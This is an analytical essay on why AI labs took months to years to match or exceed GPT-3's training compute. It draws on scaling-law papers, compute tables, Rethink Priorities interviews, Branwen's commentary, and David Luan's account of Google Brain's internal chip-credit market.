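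Branwen knew the scaling papers but was still surprised. *The Scaling Hypothesis* explains that models such as Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG had seemed to show the curves starting to bend, and Branwen had thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. A manager who held the same view in early 2020 was wrong, but could have cited published results to support it.

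GPT-3 could not show what would happen at the next jump in scale. The line fitted to the GPT-3 models gives a loss of about 1.73 nats per token at GPT-3's compute, almost exactly the level at which Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that models might have nothing more to learn from text. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models used different text mixtures and context lengths. But a sceptic could reasonably have worried that a model ten times larger would improve very little.

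Some of the best evidence on this point came from other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. They published the results in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. In each case the loss fitted a power law plus a constant:

loss = L_∞ + (x_0 / x)^α

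where x is model size or compute and L_∞ is the irreducible loss, or floor. For tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters came close to that floor. For language, the team could not yet make a meaningful estimate of the floor, even with the data from GPT-3. So they had seen what a curve looks like when it runs out, and GPT-3's did not look like that.

The best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute for every kind of data, which surprised the team and seemed to confirm the advice to favor larger models. But OpenAI had produced all these exponents with similar methods, so a shared flaw could have affected them all.

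Henighan and colleagues also found the January contradiction again, this time with small images, and were not sure how to resolve it. Their best guess was that as models grow, they learn more from each token, until they learn nearly everything they can from a single pass through the data. Beyond that point, the compute curve would bend and follow the slower data curve, and the best balance between model size and data might change. They showed that small changes in the fitted exponent moved the predicted crossing a great deal. By late 2020, OpenAI's own researchers had therefore published reasons to doubt that the curve would continue for another factor of a hundred.

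### Whether a lower loss brings useful abilities

Models such as BERT needed further training for each new task, usually on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues tested whether a large enough model could do without this training. In a few-shot test, they placed solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text before the question, and the model had to continue the pattern with its parameters unchanged. In a one-shot test they gave it one example, and in a zero-shot test only a description of the task.

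Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Larger models therefore did better without examples and also gained more from them. Results on individual tests varied greatly.

| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
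| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE-h | Answer high school reading questions | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a text | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| WiC | Tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |

Most of the earlier results came from models trained specially for the test. On TriviaQA, the earlier system could also look up documents, while GPT-3 had to answer from memory. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 saw only 32 examples of each task and slightly outscored a large version of BERT that had trained on the full set. But it did no better than chance on WiC, and it was far behind on reading comprehension.

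Critics had used the LAMBADA test to argue that further scaling was a dead end. Much of GPT-3's gain on it came from the few-shot format, in which the examples made clear that the answer should be exactly one word. The format raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With this format, even the version with 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion, so the apparent plateau was due at least partly to how researchers had posed the question. Some of the LAMBADA test had leaked into GPT-3's training text, but when Brown and colleagues removed the suspect passages, the score changed by less than half a point.

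Arithmetic showed most clearly how hard it was to forecast an ability from the loss. The model with 13 billion parameters could add and subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, and it got fewer than 10 percent of the harder problems right. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. A lab that had run careful trials up to 13 billion parameters would have seen the loss fall as predicted, but would have had little reason to expect that a larger model could add.

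Henighan and colleagues investigated such jumps by asking models of different sizes for 6 times 4. The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers like those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest answered 24 with high confidence. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly as the models grew, but a test that marks answers only right or wrong would have shown no progress until near the largest sizes. This supports the suggestion in the January paper that smooth curves can hide sudden changes. It also means that a smaller model's low score was weak evidence that a larger one would fail.

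Other results improved more gradually. For each model, about 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from real ones. They were right 76 percent of the time for the smallest model and 52 percent for GPT-3, barely better than guessing. On analogy questions from an old college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65 percent, while the average applicant had scored 57 percent.

Brown and colleagues did not expect scale to fix every weakness. They suggested that GPT-3 did badly at comparing two sentences because it reads in only one direction, and that a model that read in both directions might do better. They also thought that scaling up pure text prediction would probably reach its limits, and proposed adding images or learning from human feedback. A manager who believed in scaling could therefore have cited the GPT-3 paper to justify funding other research.

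Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to generate small images and retrained them to recognize what was in a picture. Larger models made fewer mistakes, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped improving. This gave a different reason to keep scaling, since the last small improvements in loss could still be valuable. The mathematics result was less encouraging. Larger models did better on problems harder than any in their training data, but only as much as their better performance on the training problems would predict.

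*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and that several expected abilities to keep improving in much larger models. GPT-3 had shown that a lower loss can bring useful abilities, but nobody could yet predict which abilities the next model would have.

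### Whether useful abilities bring revenue

None of the three papers tested whether anyone would pay for a model like GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote that models of this size were expensive and inconvenient to use, which might limit their practical value, but they estimated that generating 100 pages of text took only a few cents' worth of electricity. They thought developers might be able to distill the large model into smaller ones for particular tasks, though nobody had tried this at such a scale.

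OpenAI (2020) provided the first commercial evidence on June 11, 2020, two weeks after the paper, when it launched an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive a continuation. Developers could give the model a new task by showing it a few examples, so the product depended on the few-shot learning described in the paper. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, described the launch as the lab's first step into the corporate world. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* reported that OpenAI wanted to use the proceeds to fund its other research.

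The service began as a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), so at first there was little revenue to judge by. In September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had received tens of thousands of applications and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. The applications showed wide interest, but applying was free. The license was stronger evidence, since a large software company thought the model worth building on. But Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner and had provided the chips that trained GPT-3, so its decision was weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by an unconnected company would have been. A manager at the end of 2020 could still reasonably doubt that a model of this kind would pay for itself.

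The API changed opinions about what GPT-3 could do more than the paper did. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that the paper had appeared with no blog post and remarkably little interest from researchers, and that the public took notice only once people could try the model. Users posted working examples on Twitter, including kinds of writing that no benchmark covered. Branwen thought the standard scores revealed almost nothing about how inventive the model was, and suggested that researchers needed new tests for flexible writing.

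These demonstrations were selective evidence, because people shared the outputs that impressed them and left out the failures. The paper's benchmarks, which included many weak results, gave a more balanced picture. But the API also let people outside OpenAI test the model themselves. Before June 2020, a company that wanted to know whether a model of this size could help with its own work would have had to train one. Afterwards it could apply for access and type in some examples. OpenAI decided who got access and might have refused a direct competitor, but anyone could see the examples on Twitter.

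Even so, Branwen expected few organizations to change their approach to research because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

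## How long other labs took: training dates, announcement dates and size of run

Branwen's expectation held for almost a year after the GPT-3 paper. No other lab announced a dense language model of comparable size until April 2021, when the Chinese company Huawei presented PanGu-α. Over the next 13 months, Naver (a South Korean internet company), AI21 Labs (an Israeli startup) and most of the large American labs announced their own models. The table lists the best-known ones in order of announcement, with compute calculated using the 6ND rule.

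| Model | Lab | Training ended | Announced | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 (a guess) | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | – | April 2021 | 200 | – | under 1 | under 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | – | May 2021 | 204 | – | 1 or more | 0.32 or more |
| LaMDA | Google | – | May 2021 | 137 | 674 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
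| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | – | August 2021 | 178 | 300 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | – | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | Google | – | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 25.3 | 8.0 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The Gopher figures come from DeepMind's paper on the model, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which also gives the sizes of Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives LaMDA's token count and puts PaLM's compute at roughly eight times GPT-3's.

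There are only bounds on the training compute of PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA. Rethink Priorities calls a dense text-predicting model "GPT-3-like" if its training took at least 10^23 FLOP. HyperCLOVA meets that definition, but PanGu-α used less compute than that. Since PanGu-α has 200 billion parameters, it can have trained on no more than about 83 billion tokens. It was therefore larger than GPT-3 but trained on much less text.

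Small differences in the last column mean little. For Gopher, the 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.5 × 10^23, because it counts 325 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. Rae and colleagues give 6.3 × 10^23, which includes calculations that the chips had to repeat because they lacked the memory to store the results. Sevilla and colleagues expect most estimates of this kind to be right within a factor of about two. By that standard, GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher, LaMDA and OPT-175B were runs of about the same size. Megatron-Turing NLG was probably somewhat larger, and only PaLM was clearly much larger.

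### Why sparse models look larger than they were

Two famous models are missing from the table. Google published the Switch Transformer in January 2021 with about 1.5 trillion parameters, and in June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion. By parameter count alone, labs had far surpassed GPT-3 within about a year.

Both models are sparse, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) calculated the training compute of several Google models in order to estimate their energy use.

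| Google model | Trained | Parameters (billion) | Share used on each token | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | 11 | 100% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Meena | December 2019 | 2.6 | 100% | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| GShard | April 2020 | 619 | 0.25% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1,500 | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The Switch Transformer had more than eight times GPT-3's parameters but was trained with about a quarter of its compute. Putting all 1.5 trillion parameters into the 6ND rule would overstate the model's compute about a thousandfold, because it uses only a small fraction of them on each token. GShard, a translation model with 619 billion parameters, finished training in about three days. Wu Dao 2.0 has ten times GPT-3's parameters, but for the same reason that count gives almost no idea of its training compute.

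Google's chatbot Meena was dense and had only 2.6 billion parameters, but training it took more compute than training the Switch Transformer. The 6ND rule implies that Google trained it on roughly 7 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

Meena is also evidence of what Google could have done before GPT-3 appeared. The run took 30 days on 1,024 TPUs, Google's own chips. At the same speed, GPT-3's computation would have taken about 84 days on those chips, or three weeks on four times as many. By the end of 2019, then, Google had enough hardware for a run of that size and had already used about a third as much computation on a single language model. This supports the case for inertia somewhat better than AlphaGo Zero does, because Meena learned from text, though Google would still have had to split a much larger model across its chips.

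### Seven months, nineteen months or two years

DeepMind's response time depends heavily on whether one counts to the end of Gopher's training or to its announcement. DeepMind finished training the model seven months after the GPT-3 paper but did not announce it until December 2021, about nineteen months after the paper.

The time between the end of GPT-3's training and the end of Gopher's gives a third figure, but GPT-3's date is uncertain. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put Gopher about 14 months behind. Patterson and colleagues date the GPT-3 run to 2020, which would make the gap seven to eleven months. If Cottier is right, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before it published its scaling laws in January 2020, and other labs were further behind than they knew.

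Training took only a small part of DeepMind's seven months. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher on 4,096 TPUs for 920 hours, or 38 days, in November and December 2020. Their text collection also dates from November 2020. DeepMind therefore had about five months to prepare the data and software and get the run approved, which is quick if it started from nothing in May.

DeepMind was probably already working on larger language models when GPT-3 was published. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that people who later worked on Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So the seven months are not a clean measure of how long a lab needs to respond to a published result.

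Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. On that estimate, DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher around June 2021 if it had not known about GPT-3. Cottier could not tell whether the speedup came from inside knowledge before publication, from the paper, or from excitement over the API.

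Announcement dates gave outsiders a misleading picture of which labs were ahead. DeepMind had finished a larger run than Jurassic-1 eight months before AI21 Labs announced that model in August 2021. Because DeepMind had not yet announced its run, AI21, a startup, seemed to have matched OpenAI before DeepMind did.

Meta had the longest lag, releasing OPT-175B, its deliberate replication of GPT-3, in May 2022. Rethink Priorities counts this as 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that the project took only 78 days up to the end of training, including 33 days for the training run. Meta finished training in January 2022, so the project must have started around October 2021, about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta released the model four months after training ended.

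The 23 months are therefore a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy for a company with Meta's resources. By late 2021 Meta had better chips than OpenAI had used, and it could build on Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software, so the same project would have taken longer in 2020. Even so, most of the delay was time before Meta started the project. Meta may have been waiting for the cost to fall, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

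The only other explicit attempt at replication that Cottier found was by EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers who used donated computing to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if its sponsor had offered more chips, though Cottier was less sure. For a group like this, the obstacle was plainly access to computing rather than inertia or caution.

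### Whether eightfold growth was slow

The lags show how quickly other labs caught up with GPT-3. The size of the largest run is a better guide to whether the field as a whole slowed down. PaLM, announced 22 months after GPT-3, was the largest run any lab had disclosed by April 2022. It used eight times GPT-3's compute, which is three doublings, or one every 7.3 months.

Researchers have fitted several trends to the compute of earlier and later models, and the growth rates differ widely. The last column shows how much compute would grow in 22 months at each rate.

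| Baseline | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth in 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 analysis | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 | 89 times |
| Largest language models (Epoch AI) | 2020 to 2026 | 5.2 | 19 times |
| Regular-scale models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 | 15 times |
| GPT-3 to PaLM, actual | 2020 to 2022 | 7.3 | 8 times |
| Record-setting models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2016 to 2022 | 7.5 | 8 times |
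| Large-scale models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 | 5 times |

The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose database of models grew out of the one Sevilla and colleagues compiled. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Data on AI Models* gives a similar rate, a factor of 4.4 a year, for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

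GPT-3 and PaLM both set records for training compute, so the most natural comparison is with the trend for record-setting models. Compute grew from GPT-3 to PaLM at almost exactly that trend's rate. But Sevilla and colleagues fitted the trend to only a few models and warned against relying on it, because unusually expensive projects dominate the records. They also left out two of DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lengthens the trend's doubling time to about a year, which makes the growth from GPT-3 to PaLM look fast.

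The labs also outpaced the trend for large-scale models, the headline figure available in early 2022, but that trend now looks too slow. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) defined the frontier more simply, as the ten models with the most compute at any given time, and found growth of about 4.2 times a year since 2018. That rate implies a run about 14 times the size of GPT-3 by April 2022, or about 19 times at the fivefold rate. PaLM was roughly half the size that these better estimates imply.

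A factor of two is a small shortfall, equal to four to seven months of growth, in a field where compute doubles every five or six months. Epoch AI considers Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM close to the line it extrapolates from GPT-3. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 64 times GPT-3's compute after 34 months, or a doubling every 5.7 months, so most of the shortfall had gone by then.

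The growth was also uneven. Megatron-Turing NLG came out more than 16 months after GPT-3, and its training run was only 2.7 times as large, which is a doubling about every 11 months. PaLM came out six months later with a run almost three times as large as Megatron-Turing NLG's. Any slowness was therefore in the first year and a half after GPT-3. That period looks slightly less slow by training date, because Gopher's run had secretly passed GPT-3's in size by the end of 2020. Labs may also have trained larger models that they never disclosed.

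Sevilla and colleagues suggest that undisclosed models may be one reason the largest runs grew more slowly than others between 2016 and 2022. Another possible reason is the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply its best processors and cloud customers complained of queues for computing time. They also suggest that companies were reaching the limits of their budgets, and that few engineers knew how to divide very large models among thousands of chips. The paper does not test these hypotheses against each other. The shortage best fits the timing of a lull after GPT-3, although DeepMind and Google trained on Google's own chips and so did not depend on Nvidia.

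### Whether GPT-3 arrived early

If GPT-3 was far ahead of its time, a pause afterwards needs no special explanation, because the rest of the field would have taken time to reach the same size at its usual rate of growth. Cottier tried to measure how early GPT-3 was by combining three estimates of when people would have expected a model like it.

For the first estimate, he extended the average trend in training compute and found that it reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. This method probably makes GPT-3 look more surprising than it was, because the average model is always much smaller than the largest. He gave the estimate a weight of 30 percent.

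His second estimate took into account that some models always use far more compute than average. Language models with ten times the trend line's compute, such as Meena, were common, so he looked for the date when the trend line reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That was late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He gave this estimate half of the total weight.

The third came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab and who thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier than otherwise. Cottier counted it as 12 months. He gave it the remaining 20 percent because it was an offhand remark and answered a slightly different question. The weighted average is

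0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier therefore concluded that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. At an ordinary pace of progress, it would have come around April 2021.

The interval is too narrow, as Cottier acknowledges, because the first two estimates use the same data and are likely to be wrong together. The result also depends heavily on the weights. The individual estimates run from 2 months to 25, and nothing in the data justifies giving the second more weight than the first. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-3 was early, but not to say by how many months.

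Under the central estimate of how early GPT-3 was, the dates fit a return to trend fairly well. Other labs' first comparable models appeared between April and August 2021, about when the trend would have produced GPT-3. PaLM followed in April 2022 with eight times GPT-3's compute, compared with the five times expected from a year of fivefold growth after April 2021. On this reading, the other labs were never behind the trend. But if GPT-3 was only two months early, the same growth rate implies a run almost 15 times its size by April 2022, and PaLM was well below that. Whether the pause was a return to trend depends mostly on which of Cottier's methods one trusts.

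Epoch AI's data offer some independent support. Among the ten largest language models at each point in time, Epoch AI found that growth in training compute slowed to about five times a year around June 2020, though the 90 percent interval for the date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. It attributes the slowdown to language models having started small and grown unusually fast until they used as much compute as the largest AI systems of any kind. After that, they could grow only as fast as those systems. GPT-3 came at about the point where this catching up ended, so projecting the growth of 2018 and 2019 into 2021 would have given too high a figure.

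Training compute stayed on trend after May 2020, which counts against the idea that something unusual held labs back. But this doesn't show that the usual pace was the right one, because the trend only reflects how much compute labs chose to use. If they had all been too timid for a decade, the trend would have been lower, and a timid response to GPT-3 would have matched it.

### The forecast of runs 100 times larger

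Andy Jones, the researcher who had estimated GPT-3's computing cost at $5 million, expected a much faster response. In July 2020 he wrote that he thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. He estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so he found it plausible that one of them would spend $1 billion or more on a larger GPT. He thought the only remaining obstacle was that executives treated language research as a sideline.

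When Jones wrote, the best-known estimate of compute growth was still OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. At that rate, the hundredfold increase he predicted would take almost 23 months. He later said that 18 months was about the longest period he would describe as "months", and in that time the same trend gives only a 39-fold increase. So he was predicting that GPT-3 would make companies increase compute faster than the fastest trend anyone had measured, when growth was about to slow down.

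Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a model trained with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, although Google had published one with many times GPT-3's parameters. Google's model, the Switch Transformer, used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that reality had fallen substantially short of what he had feared. He called his post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions.

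He still saw a substantial chance that a lab would reveal something ten times larger within 18 months. It is unclear whether he meant 18 months from the original post or from his reply. If he meant from the post, the period ended in January 2022, when the largest disclosed run had used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. If he meant from the reply, it ended around October 2022, by which time PaLM had come close, at eight times. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass 100 times GPT-3's compute was Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, three and a half years after GPT-3.

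Jones thought his forecast was wrong because he had assumed that many other people would react to GPT-3 much as he did. He had changed his own plans completely, but he was an outlier. He still believed that the large companies could afford runs many times bigger, but he had underestimated how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled the budgets.

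## What the labs believed about scale and how they divided their computers

Jones blamed the failure of his forecast on how hard it was to convince people with large budgets. Gwern Branwen had given much the same explanation in 2020, when he commented under Jones's post that Google's two AI laboratories did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. Branwen thought that Google Brain, the company's in-house research group, was too practical and focused on the short term to spend heavily on speculation. He thought it would train something like GShard, a huge translation model, mostly because it expected to use the result in Google Translate.

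DeepMind was patient enough, and it was willing to spend heavily on a method once it worked, as it did with its programs for Go and the video game StarCraft. But Branwen thought that it had a different theory of intelligence, and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis expected to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can, by reproducing the human brain one module at a time. Researchers with that plan still had to invent most of the modules, so they had no strong reason to think that a bigger text predictor would lead to AGI.

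OpenAI also lacked DeepMind's secure funding from Google and large staff, so Branwen compared its strategy to a startup's bet. If the scaling hypothesis was true, good results would bring in money for more computing, which would produce better results. If it was false, OpenAI would lose little, because it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods. On this account, the bet made sense for OpenAI even at modest odds, and its apparently stronger faith in scaling may partly have been a weaker lab's willingness to gamble.

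Branwen didn't accept that as an excuse for the others, and said they lacked "the courage of their convictions". A run like GPT-3 cost little compared with what Google had already spent on game-playing programs and self-driving cars, so DeepMind could have paid for one without giving up its main plan.

Branwen made this diagnosis from outside the labs and could not see how quickly it was going out of date. In 2021, Branwen wrote that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling or wanted to commit the resources, but by then DeepMind had finished Gopher without announcing it. In 2022, after DeepMind and Google Brain had both published large language models, Branwen judged that they had moved enormously towards scaling since GPT-3, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly, but admitted not knowing enough about what went on inside them.

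Branwen found Meta harder to explain. The company kept buying hardware, and some of its best research on sound and video depended on scale, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, kept dismissing scaling. Branwen guessed that Meta researchers who believed in scaling felt discouraged from saying so. That would help explain why Meta took so long to start its copy of GPT-3, but Branwen offered no evidence from inside the company.

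The 2021 comment also accused OpenAI of complacency as it turned into a software business. This counts against the claim that labs lacked only conviction, because by Branwen's own account OpenAI had more conviction than anyone, yet it took until March 2023 to release a model with about 64 times GPT-3's compute. Disbelief may explain why other labs had not trained their own GPT-3 by May 2020, but it can't fully explain why nobody trained a model 100 times larger in the following year.

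### Rich labs and poor labs

Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities reached a conclusion close to Branwen's through case studies of nine language models. He found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3. Before they saw OpenAI's results, they lacked only the insight that such models would be very useful and that scaling would improve them so predictably. For most other developers, the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train very large models.

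Cottier was 85 percent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with such a company, and not from a university, government lab or independent group working alone. No single explanation therefore fits the whole field, because a university lab couldn't have trained GPT-3 even if it fully believed in scaling, whereas Google could have if it had been convinced.

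His ranking of what sped up later models also supports this division. He put publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated computing and free software. Publicity can change the minds of people who already have chips and engineers, but it doesn't supply either.

The evidence for these findings is fairly thin. Cottier interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. He warned that many of his main conclusions rest on logical argument and intuition, with little hard evidence.

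One of his correspondents, Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked with models such as BERT, disagreed with part of the account. Turc considered GPT-3 impressive engineering but did not think it had surprised researchers at the cutting edge. Turc thought Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but was unsure whether it would have been a priority. If a lab expected such a result but ranked it below other work, a better scaling paper would not have helped much.

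### What Google and DeepMind were already building

Geoffrey Irving's account of DeepMind's early work on language models makes its seven-month response to GPT-3 look less like a sudden change of mind. Irving told Cottier that the researchers wanted to use the models for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They wanted a model that could communicate with people, and they were interested in schemes that apply a model repeatedly to parts of a hard problem.

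Some people at DeepMind had a reason to build large language models that did not depend on believing the scaling hypothesis. The laboratory's leaders may not have shared their enthusiasm, since GPT-3 would hardly have added an organizational push if the project had already had all the support it needed. Irving's remark is a single recollection by a senior member of the Gopher team, but he gave a rival some of the credit, which people seldom do when they are trying to exaggerate their own role.

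It is harder to argue that Google doubted the value of scale. In October 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Google published T5, which was seven times larger. In 2020, a reader of Jones's post pointed to T5 and said it would not be surprising if Google released a model with a trillion parameters that year. Google published the Switch Transformer, which had well over a trillion parameters, in January 2021.

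Google trained the Switch Transformer with only about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Its researchers believed in adding parameters but wanted to do so with less compute, whereas OpenAI was willing to use the compute that a dense model required.

Branwen thought sparse models were a distraction. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from 2022, describes them as mostly a trick for saving compute and boasting to people who don't know how little the models' parameter counts mean. In a note added later, Branwen acknowledged that the best models of 2025 included sparse ones, though they hardly resembled the Switch Transformer. Google was therefore early with an idea that proved useful. In 2020, however, having sparse models as a cheaper option may have made it easier for Google to put off the expensive experiment.

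At least one leading researcher at Google, Noam Shazeer, had wanted very large models for years. Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, worked on Mesh-TensorFlow, software for dividing a model among many chips. Shazeer (2025) explained it in slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The programmer arranges the chips in a grid and chooses which dimensions of the model to split along each side of the grid. Each chip multiplies its own portion of the numbers, and then the chips add their partial results.

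One of the slides is titled "I Told You So". The software is better evidence of Shazeer's foresight than a claim made in 2025, because few people would write a tool for splitting transformers among chips unless they expected to train models too large for one chip. His belief in scale was not enough to produce a GPT-3 at Google, since he also needed a large share of the company's chips.

### The market for chips at Google Brain

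David Luan led engineering at OpenAI, then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models and helping to run Google Brain, before starting the company Adept in January 2022. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, he said that Brain divided its computers through an internal market called the Brain Credit Marketplace. Each researcher received credits and used them to buy time on chips, at prices that depended on supply and demand.

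The system worked well enough for small projects, but Luan said that someone who wanted to do a giant run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. Suppose twenty researchers hold equal credits, each can normally rent a twentieth of the chips, and one of them wants all the chips for two months. Bidding more aggressively would only raise the price and use up that researcher's credits sooner. The researcher would need everyone else's credits, and each colleague who agreed would give up two months of their own research for a small part in someone else's.

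At OpenAI, by contrast, managers could decide which projects got resources. Luan compared his job there to managing a portfolio. He persuaded people to gather around a few ideas, moved resources to the ones that worked and shut down some of the others. He said nobody did this at Google while he was there. He thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and said that if it had, "they would have destroyed us."

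Google's system made sense when it began. Luan said that between 2012 and 2017, a researcher and a few friends could write a paper that changed the field, and spreading the chips widely suits that kind of work. He thought most labs failed to notice that this had changed in 2017. Google's system stayed in place through inertia after another kind of research became more valuable, and under such a system a large run can fail to happen without anyone rejecting it.

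Researchers also had a professional reason to avoid simply enlarging an existing model. When Luan helped write the GPT-2 paper, the description of the model was so short that he and his co-author expected senior people in the field to complain that the paper contained nothing new. A Google researcher who gave up credits for such a run would have risked the same complaint. According to Luan, OpenAI had decided to pursue large results whether or not the methods were novel.

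Luan's account also conflicts with Branwen's inference, from Google's published models, that Google didn't believe in scale. Luan was a manager at OpenAI, Google's closest rival, while it was scaling up GPT-3, and he worried every day that Shazeer would get there first. He knew that Google had the chips, the inventors of the transformer and a researcher who had publicly said he wanted a trillion-parameter model. After he moved to Google, Luan concluded that its researchers had been "fighting valiantly" but couldn't gather enough resources.

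There are two reasons to treat this story with care. Luan joined Google only after he had worked on GPT-3, so he saw the market only after the period that matters most and had to infer its earlier effects. The market also can't have blocked every large run, because Google completed the large Meena run in late 2019 and announced the much larger PaLM three months after Luan started Adept. Either important projects could get chips in some other way, or Google changed the rules once it wanted a larger model.

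Luan also had a stake in the conclusion he drew. He had been one of the people pushing OpenAI to make big bets, and in the same interview he argued that a newer kind of company, the kind he was building, would beat the big labs for similar reasons. His claim that the market existed is more reliable than his view of its consequences, because he described the market in detail and told his hosts they could ask anyone at Google about it.

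Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a 2025 Stanford eCorner talk, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer paper in 2017. He said the company didn't take the work seriously enough or necessarily invest in more compute for it. He added that Google was too scared to show chatbots to the public because chatbots say dumb things. That fear could help explain why Google didn't release models such as LaMDA, but it doesn't explain why the company hadn't trained a larger one.

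Brin did not blame a lack of resources. Google had been designing its own AI chips for about twelve years and had data centers that few companies could match in scale. Luan said the same about Google's computing power, though he had spent those years competing with the company. Their agreement fits the Meena run and is more useful than either man's opinion about motives.

Founders rarely criticize their own companies so directly, but by December 2025 Google was again among the leaders in AI, so the admission did Brin little harm and made a good story of recovery. He also wasn't close to all the work he was describing. He recalled telling Jeff Dean to do whatever he wanted when Dean was building up neural networks in his division, and being only mildly interested to hear that the networks could tell cats from dogs.

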